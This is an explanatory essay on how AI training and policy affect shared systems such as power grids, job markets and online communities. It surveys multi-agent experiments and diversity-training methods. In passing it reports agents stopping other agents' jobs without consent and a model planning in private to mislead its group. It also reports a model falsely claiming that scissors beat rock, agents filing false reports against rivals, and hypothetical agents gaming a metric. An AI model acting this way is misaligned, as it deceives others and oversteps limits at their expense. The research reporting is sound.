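| The mix of responses causes it | Stories that are all alike, errors that many employers share | An objective that covers many responses at once |
| A company's decision causes it | Where to build data centres, how to crawl the web | Permits, charges, contracts and company policy |

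#### Harms that add up

Preference training could account for additive harms with a small change. The developer would estimate the damage from one more response of a given kind (the marginal damage) and subtract it from the reward score, much as Pigou's tax adds the damage from a good to its price.

Take electricity. Muller's damage estimate for US data centres, divided by their yearly electricity use, comes to roughly 10 cents per kWh. Suppose an AI agent can do a task by a long route that uses 100 Wh and scores 0.80, or by a short route that uses 10 Wh and scores 0.795. The long route does about 1 cent of damage and the short one 0.1 cents. If the developer treats 1 cent as worth 0.01 of score, the results after the penalty are 0.790 and 0.794, and the short route wins. The calculation requires no information about anyone else's requests. (The 10 cents is an average, and a careful developer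 would want the damage from an extra kWh, which can be quite different.)

Penalizing this harm in training is harder when the damage from each additional request changes from day to day. One more application to a public office doesn't affect others while the office has spare capacity, but it delays everyone once the office is full. A penalty fixed during training would be too high on quiet days and too low on busy ones. A charge or limit that the office sets based on its current queue would work better, and training could then teach agents to respect it.

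#### Harms from the mix

One could try to treat sameness in the same way, by subtracting a fixed amount from each answer's score. In the two-answer example, when 55% of users get A, one more A adds 0.055 to the penalty and one more B adds 0.045. Subtracting these amounts from the scores leaves both answers at 0.545.

But A and B now have the same penalised score, so a developer who maximises that score has no reason to prefer a 55–45 split to giving everyone A. If the penalty on A is too high by 0.001, everyone gets B. A drift penalty would break the tie, but it would return the model to its starting mix, even if that was 90% A. To hold the share at 55%, the developer has to keep recalculating the penalties on A and B from the current shares, which means training on many responses together, however the developer describes it.

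Even this covers only one company's responses. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the users, and four of them give everyone A. If the fifth company applies the penalty to its own users and splits them 55–45, 91% of all users still get A. If it applies the penalty to the whole market, its best policy is to give all its users B, which cuts A's share to 80%. Its users would then get the slightly lower-scoring answer for the benefit of everyone else, and the company would need to know what its rivals' models were producing. Competition gives it a motive to do this only if users value an unusual answer.

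*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the more general claim that alignment "does not compose", meaning that several systems can each meet their specification and still produce a bad result together. The paper cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did but followed the principles less well. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody had shown that the single models followed the principles perfectly.

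#### Harms from company decisions

Changing how a chatbot answers questions would not have moved the gas turbines out of Southaven. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, states that model behaviour alone can't mitigate every risk from AI. Anyone who wants to reduce harms like those from the turbines has to influence the company responsible for them.

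A crawler that collects training data follows a schedule set by engineers, but an agent that opens web pages for a user makes choices that training can affect, such as whether to download 5 pages or 200. The cover letters on Freelancer.com resulted from both the platform's decision to offer the button and the behaviour of the model that wrote them. Training the model might make the letters more varied, but it wouldn't make them good evidence of the applicant's own ability again.

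### Raters who disagree

Preference training pools the choices of people who want different things. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The researchers assume that how much a person likes a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between people. They also assume that the trained model chooses between two responses with probabilities fitted to the pooled choices.

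They prove that, if users' requests resemble those in training, such a model has exactly the same effect on everyone's average welfare as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each request and gives the response that rater chooses. If 60% of raters choose A, 60% of users get A. Everyone got A in the two-answer example because the developer pushed harder for a high score. A model fitted to the raters' choices reproduces their disagreement, which disappears when the developer instead maximises a score based on those choices.

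The lottery doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from A instead of B, and the other 10 would each lose 20. B is better by 110 units in total, yet the lottery picks A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly such a lottery can do compared with the best policy. They did not find this extreme pattern in four sets of real preferences on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

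One remedy is to maximise total welfare on condition that no person or group falls below a chosen floor. This gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Under pooled preference training, some of these people did worse than if the model had picked between the responses at random. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but it lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for this drop.

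A floor could protect some of the people who depend on a shared system. If a developer also collected the preferences of employers who read AI-written cover letters, it could set a floor for employers as a group. But next year's bidders haven't rated any responses, so they would have no floor unless someone represented them.

More fundamentally, the analysis misses harms from the mix of responses, because it adds up each person's welfare request by request and its features describe only one request and one response. Those features leave out how many other people got the same response, so a river metaphor counts the same whether one user gets it or everyone does. Pooled training can sacrifice people with unusual tastes, and the floors address that defect, but protecting the variety of what everyone reads would take a further term, like the squared shares in the two-answer example.

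### What developers ask of their models

A developer can also write down how it wants a model to weigh effects on society, and train the model on that document. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the best-known examples, which differ on how a model should weigh these effects.

#### Anthropic

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and says Claude should balance helping individuals with avoiding "broader harms". It treats Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices" because Claude talks with so many people. It also warns against homogenized views, but gives less weight to harms that Claude causes only distantly.

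Models should correct for what raters can't see by thinking in policies, because deciding how to answer a message is in effect deciding how to answer everyone who sends it. A model can reason about the total effect of those answers even if no rater ever scored it. It could carry out the 55–45 split without knowing about any other conversation, since each copy could choose A with a probability of 0.55. A model using judgement can also consider shared systems that nobody thought to list in a rulebook.

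There is also a good case for discounting distant harm. A worker who asks for a cover letter benefits directly, while any effect on the labour market depends on the choices of thousands of other workers and employers. A model that wrote a deliberately weak letter would hurt this worker and do almost nothing for the market. Askell and colleagues stress that too much caution has real downsides, and they are right about such cases.

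The policy view multiplies a tiny effect by millions of users, but harm to a shared system is nearly always distant, so the discount shrinks it again. Askell and colleagues leave the model to weigh the two using its overall judgement, which makes it hard to predict how a model would treat a given shared system. The model also lacks the figures it would need, such as how often other models give the same answer or how full the public office is.

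#### OpenAI

By contrast, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not "a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In one example, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company when a user requests it, without first asking the user to justify the business, even though tobacco does enormous harm in total.

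OpenAI argues that if a model chose what to obey according to the company's view of the social good, the company would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. This argument is especially strong for shared systems, because using one company's theory of the common good to guide the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive would be a kind of homogenization, and harder to notice than a repeated metaphor. OpenAI also points out that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows how people will use its answer. Such a model will often misjudge its effect on a market or an online community.

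But the argument applies to letting the model decide, not to training it with shared systems in mind. A model trained with a penalty on squared shares gives more varied answers without pursuing a social goal of its own. People at the company chose that objective, and they can publish and defend it. If benefiting humanity is the company's job, that job includes measuring the combined effect of its models' responses, so OpenAI's position strengthens the case for measuring it.

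OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. This brings OpenAI a little closer to Anthropic's approach.

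The position on the common good, however, looks much the same. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one overall, but regrets that OpenAI removed a section on loving humanity and moved the rule about controlling side effects from a level nobody can override to one users can override.

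According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Whether this covers harm to shared systems depends on whether an "action" is a single response or all similar responses taken together. Writing one more cover letter has almost no foreseeable effect, but writing them for everybody would foreseeably lead employers to stop trusting them.

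Both companies say their models don't always follow these documents, so a sentence in either one is evidence of what the company wants, not of what its models do.

#### What the public wants

A public consultation gives some support to OpenAI's reluctance to define the common good. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants reached no consensus on whether the chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual preferences.

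Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose looking for a fair procedure instead of an agreed set of values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair. That is true, but this disagreement is easier to manage, and societies settle it well enough to run elections and planning inquiries.

The 2023 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was abstract. People who disagree about the common good in general might still agree that a chatbot should not give every jobseeker the same letter or flood a volunteer project with reports. A better consultation would show people pairs of answers and ask how much quality they would give up for more variety. Developers need that number to set the penalty on sameness. The two-answer example only assumed a value of 0.05.

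## Have models been trained to protect shared systems, and did it work?

Researchers have had some success training language models to cooperate in small games and to give more varied answers. These studies have mostly used games and writing tasks rather than measurements of the condition of a real grid, market or online community. How much this training could add depends partly on how well models share without it.

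### How models share without special training

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents that each act for a different person but draw on one resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight. All the jobs draw on one budget of tokens, the units of text that models process, which is too small to finish them all. The score is the total value of the finished jobs divided by the highest value the budget allows.

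With Claude Opus 5, teams of separate agents reached 30% of the best outcome, even though they could message one another, while a single coordinator acting for everybody reached 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Missing information may explain part of the gap, because each separate agent starts with only one request, while the coordinator sees them all at once.

Agents seem to have failed more from inaction than from greed. As team size rose from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank colleagues' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so the value of finished jobs is a poor measure of how fairly agents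 share.

Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size. Teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when their lead was told to rank jobs by value.

Instructions worked very well in another setting, a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. Teams using Opus 5 booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases. This rose to 95.3% when the teams were told to give urgent patients a same-day visit instead of an alternative, act on information that arrives through another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3%, but it did not get these instructions, so the result doesn't show that separate agents are better. The instructions also describe almost exactly what the score measures, and the researchers could write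 them only because they knew how the teams failed.

#### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents can crowd onto the same resource even when they have better information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had nine agents choose simultaneously between two servers. One server could finish six jobs and the other could finish two. All nine agents saw a record showing that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, so about six jobs succeeded, three failed and the smaller server stayed idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished fewer than five jobs on average.

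If eight agents choose the larger server, a ninth that joins them has a 6 in 9 chance of success, but it would be certain to succeed at the smaller one. The agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so they could spread out only by choosing partly at random. If each had picked the larger server with a probability of 0.74, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. A model also needs to choose partly at random to split users 55–45 between two good answers, and most of these models did not do so without help.

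Giving each agent a different random number, with no advice on how to use it, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number made Sol do worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server whatever its number, but it averaged 7.46 jobs once a rule sent low-numbered agents to the smaller server and the rest to the larger one.

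#### Nobody responsible for the whole

A team can also neglect the overall result because each agent looks after its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The teams' programs also saved money by treating fewer patients, since the agents had conflicting goals for safety and cost.

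Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they found a harmful failure they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap across models. The link was weaker when agents built a news recommender, so this diffusion of responsibility probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it.

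#### The shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that later researchers have often reused. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

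If every agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the fishing can continue for the full 12 months. If one agent takes 11, the remaining 49 tons double to 98, and the group has to catch 2 tons less the next month to bring the lake back to 100. If all five share that cut equally, the agent that took 11 gains 1 ton and loses 0.4, while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them.

GPT-4o did best of 15 models tested in 2024. It made the shared resource last 12 months in 53% of runs across the lake scenario and two similar ones. Agents overused the resource 22% more when they could not talk to each other. Telling agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last four months longer on average.

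Some newer models do better. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) repeated the lake test with groups of five copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and the groups lasted 12 months in all five runs. But when the researchers replaced one of the five with a copy trained on documents that described AI users as exploitative, none of the 15 groups lasted the year. In every run, the replacement made private plans in its first month to mislead the others.

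### Training models to cooperate

Ordinary training can make cooperative models greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. Copies of a model played three repeated two-player games, and each copy learned only from its own reward. Every model initially cooperated at least some of the time in the simplest game, the prisoner's dilemma, but all of them ended up greedy in all three games.

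Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, shows why. In each round, two players divide 10 coins, and each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than 10 in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

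If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other player can take all 10 coins, worth 100 points. If both ask for all 10, each gets 5, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Asking for everything therefore earns the player with the losing hand 5 points and reduces the other player's score by 50. Over many rounds, two players who always ask for everything average 27.5 points each, while two who let whoever has the winning hand take all the coins average 50.

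#### Rewarding the total

The simplest remedy is to reward each model with the sum of both players' points. Leaving the coins then earns 100 points instead of 55. On GovSim's lake, the same kind of reward would turn the greedy agent's net gain of 0.6 tons into a loss of 1 ton, because the group loses 2 tons when the agent takes 1.

Models trained on the total reward averaged 49.9 points when paired with one another, almost the maximum. But they kept giving when their partner did not. Against models trained on their own reward, they averaged only 17.5 points, while their opponents averaged 50.6.

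#### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted models that cooperate without being so easy to exploit, so they adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. It relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better an action turns out than the player's average result from the same position. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. In simplified form, leaving out the greater weight on recent rounds:

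weight on an action = own advantage now + β × (sum of own earlier advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1, and leaving the coins has an advantage of −1 for the player who leaves them and +4 for the other player.

- If the player's earlier advantages add up to +0.5, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1, and training makes generosity likelier.
- If they add up to −0.5, the weight is −1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3, and training makes generosity less likely.

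The model therefore learns to be generous when it has done well in the game and to hold back when it has done badly. Training requires access to the other player's rewards, but using the trained model does not.

| Model's training | Opponent's training | Model's points per round | Opponent's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total reward | Total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
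| Total reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the benefit of full cooperation for much better protection against greedy players. Piche and colleagues tested this further by training new models to get as many points as they could from a fixed opponent. A new model trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to take most of the points, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. One trained against an Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more points.

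The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family, Olmo, broke down and produced malformed text.

A deeper problem is that reciprocity protects players who can retaliate, which a shared system often can't. In a two-player game, withholding cooperation hurts only the offender, but on a lake shared by five agents, one that answered overfishing by taking more fish would hurt everybody. Models trained with Advantage Alignment also exploited partners who always cooperated (see the last row of the table). Volunteers who keep a website open to everyone are in much the same position as those partners. Piche and colleagues cite the crawlers that overloaded SourceHut as a real case of the conflict they study, but the volunteers who run such a site are not players in a game between crawlers.

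Related methods can also be used to exploit other models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes language models that steered other learning models towards cooperation in some games and towards outcomes that maximised the steering models' own payoff in others.

#### Larger groups and scarce resources

Two experiments with simpler learning programs are closer to the problem of a shared resource. *Kant-Q* (2026) tested such programs on GovSim's lake, with up to 200 players. During training, all the players try the same catch at once, so each learns what would happen if everybody did the same. Every player learned to take 10 tons a month (the lake grows with the number of players), and nobody overused the lake. Players rewarded for the group's total catch learned roughly how much to take together, but they divided it unequally, and in 16% of cases a player's monthly catch was too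 large. *Kant-Q*'s method depends on the players being alike, but users of a shared system can have unequal claims on it, as a hospital and a cryptocurrency mine do on a power grid.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes agents that harvest apples from a shared orchard. A reward model learned from data gave less credit for harvesting where few apples were left, an adjustment that a fixed penalty can't make.

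Training a model to think well of people may not help. Kumar and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents in which most AI users try to help others. Groups of these copies lasted 12 months on the lake in only 6 of 15 runs, while groups without this training lasted in all five of theirs. This is weak evidence against cooperative training in general, because the documents were about chatbot users, not fishing, and the training caused some formatting errors. But the runs do show that a benevolent outlook is not enough to manage a shared resource well.

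### "Social welfare" without third parties

Some training objectives leave out everybody except the user and the model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, reward a model for "social welfare", which they define as:

social welfare = √(user's welfare × model's welfare)

Answer quality makes up half of the user's welfare score, and brevity and speed make up the rest. The model's score combines answer quality, brevity and how well the model follows a required form of game-theoretic reasoning. Social welfare is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, so a user score of 0.9 and a model score of 0.4 give 0.6. If either score is zero, social welfare is also zero, which prevents training from neglecting one side entirely.

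GTAlign raised this score by 7.2% on tasks like those in training, and people's satisfaction ratings rose by 11.3%. It may well produce a better assistant, but a cover letter that is good, short and quick to produce gets a high score regardless of how it affects other applicants. A third factor for the effects on everyone else would be easy to add to the formula, but someone would have to measure those effects.

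### Training for variety

Developers have made more progress against sameness. When researchers repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to invent a random person, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, reduced this kind of repetition by changing which responses training compares:

1. The model writes many responses to the same prompt.
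2. A reward model or a simple rule scores them.
3. From the responses with scores near the top, the method picks the one least like the others. From those near the bottom, it picks the most typical.
4. Training makes the first response likelier and the second less likely.

Standard preference training compares the best-scoring response with the worst-scoring one. The new method compares a whole set of responses, which it must do to penalize sameness. In a task that involved inventing people, their names, cities and jobs were up to 45.6% more varied than after standard preference training, and quality was slightly better. In a story-writing task, variety rose by 74.6% and quality stayed about the same.

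Developers can choose how much quality to risk by setting how close to the top score a response must come. Making the model's word choices more random is a worse way to get variety, because quality fell sharply when Lanchantin and colleagues tried it.

Other results also suggest that training can make outputs more varied with little loss of quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a method that rewards diversity and quality together. Across five benchmarks, it improved both more than training on quality alone did. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), stories generally became more varied while their quality held up, though for one of the models an alternative method produced more variety on most measures. Many of these quality scores were automatic, so readers might notice losses that the scores don't reflect.

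In mathematics and similar subjects, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt but often narrows the range of solutions it can find over many attempts. *EliteReplay* (2026) counters this narrowing by saving different good solutions from the original model and using them during training. This preserved more of the model's correct strategies and kept accuracy high.

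*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research which found that current methods cannot preserve variety only where it is useful. For example, a model should vary its metaphors but not the dose of a medicine. The paper also cites evidence that preference-tuned models keep more variety than others among their high-quality answers, so some of the variety that training removes may not be worth keeping.

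Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured variety of models' responses, so retraining may not be necessary. But training has the advantage of changing what every user gets by default, without anyone having to think of using a different prompt.

These experiments measured variety in what a model writes, not in what people publish with its help. If a model offers ten different story ideas and most users pick the same one, their stories will still be alike. Researchers could check this by repeating Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with an ordinary model and one trained for variety, then comparing how varied the two sets of finished stories are.

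### From games to real systems

Games have agreed payoffs, few players and quick results. Everyone can see how many fish are left in GovSim's lake, but people disagree about how to measure the health of Wikipedia or the fairness of a job market. A developer who trains a model to improve such a system has to choose a measure, and the model may learn to score better on that measure without helping the system.

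The share of bug reports that identify a real flaw was a useful indicator for curl. If a developer trained agents to raise that share, the agents could split one flaw into five reports, or report only trivial flaws that are easy to confirm. The share would rise, but volunteers would have more to read and serious flaws would go unreported. Similarly, an agent trained to shorten the queue at a public office could talk people out of applying.

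Time is another obstacle, because reinforcement learning needs many trials, each with a result attributable to the model's actions. Researchers needed months of bids on Freelancer.com to detect the effect of AI-written letters. A simulated market could provide quick trials, but the model would also learn to exploit any mistakes in the simulation.

The evidence so far shows that training can change how a model treats a known partner in a game with fixed rules. It is unknown whether the same methods would protect a real system. Shared computing budgets and web servers are the best places to test this, because software already records their load and capacity.

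### Instructions, coordinators, quotas and prices

Unlike every alternative, training makes a model behave the same way even where there are no rules and nobody is in charge. Partly for this reason, Paliskara and colleagues call for research on training agents to consider other agents and their users. But training covers only the models whose developers choose to do it, and in Kumar and colleagues' lake experiment, one badly trained agent ruined the resource for everyone.

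Instructions are quicker and cheaper, as the clinic showed, but they work only if agents follow them. Voluntary agreements between agents look weaker still. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, including one about a shared lake. The models departed from their publicly announced action in 56.6% of cases. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises of their own, and some departures did the group no harm. Even so, relying on agreements that carry no penalty for breaking them would be unwise.

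Coordinators suit a company or laboratory that can appoint one, but nobody can appoint one for the whole web. If one model managed an entire market, a single mistake could affect everyone in it.

Quotas and other enforced limits protect a system regardless of the agents' goals. A limit of 10 tons each would have stopped the exploitative agent on the lake. An enforced check also helped in a study by Paliskara and colleagues, where agents placed group orders, often before reading a message with another user's request. Written rules against this helped, but teams still did much worse than a coordinator. The researchers then reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, orders met the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it.

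Agents can abuse the systems that enforce limits on them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings, with half of the agents trained or told to behave badly. At first, any report removed the accused agent immediately. Agents trained to behave badly filed false reports against competitors, and in two of the three settings the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt then tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best version removed half as many good agents while catching the same share of bad ones.

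Prices are more flexible than quotas because they let people use more of a resource when it is worth more to them. On the lake, a charge worth 1.6 tons for each ton over the limit would equal the loss to the other four agents, so it would give a selfish agent the same incentive as training on the group's total. A charge worth 0.5 tons would not deter the agent, which would still gain 0.1 tons. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax set below the harm to others accounts for only part of that harm.

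The effect of a tax also depends on what is taxed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, carbon emissions, computing operations and the tokens companies sell. A token tax would rise roughly in line with electricity use, but it would do little for volunteers who check bug reports, because a false report uses few tokens and can take hours to disprove.

When the harm is congestion, the price should rise and fall with the load. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends such pricing for shared computing, so that agents take account of the delays they cause others. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) shows that a charge based on the system's current state works only if the authority can observe that state, and that even then users may settle into a stable pattern that is not the best available. Pricing therefore depends on good measurement,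 as training does, but an authority can correct a wrong price much faster than developers can retrain every model.

For electricity, computing and server load, enforced limits and prices look like the better first step. Training can then help agents work within them, for example by running long jobs at night. Sameness in models' answers can't be measured as each answer goes out, and nobody would want a quota on particular metaphors, so the most direct remedy is to change how developers train and prompt their models.
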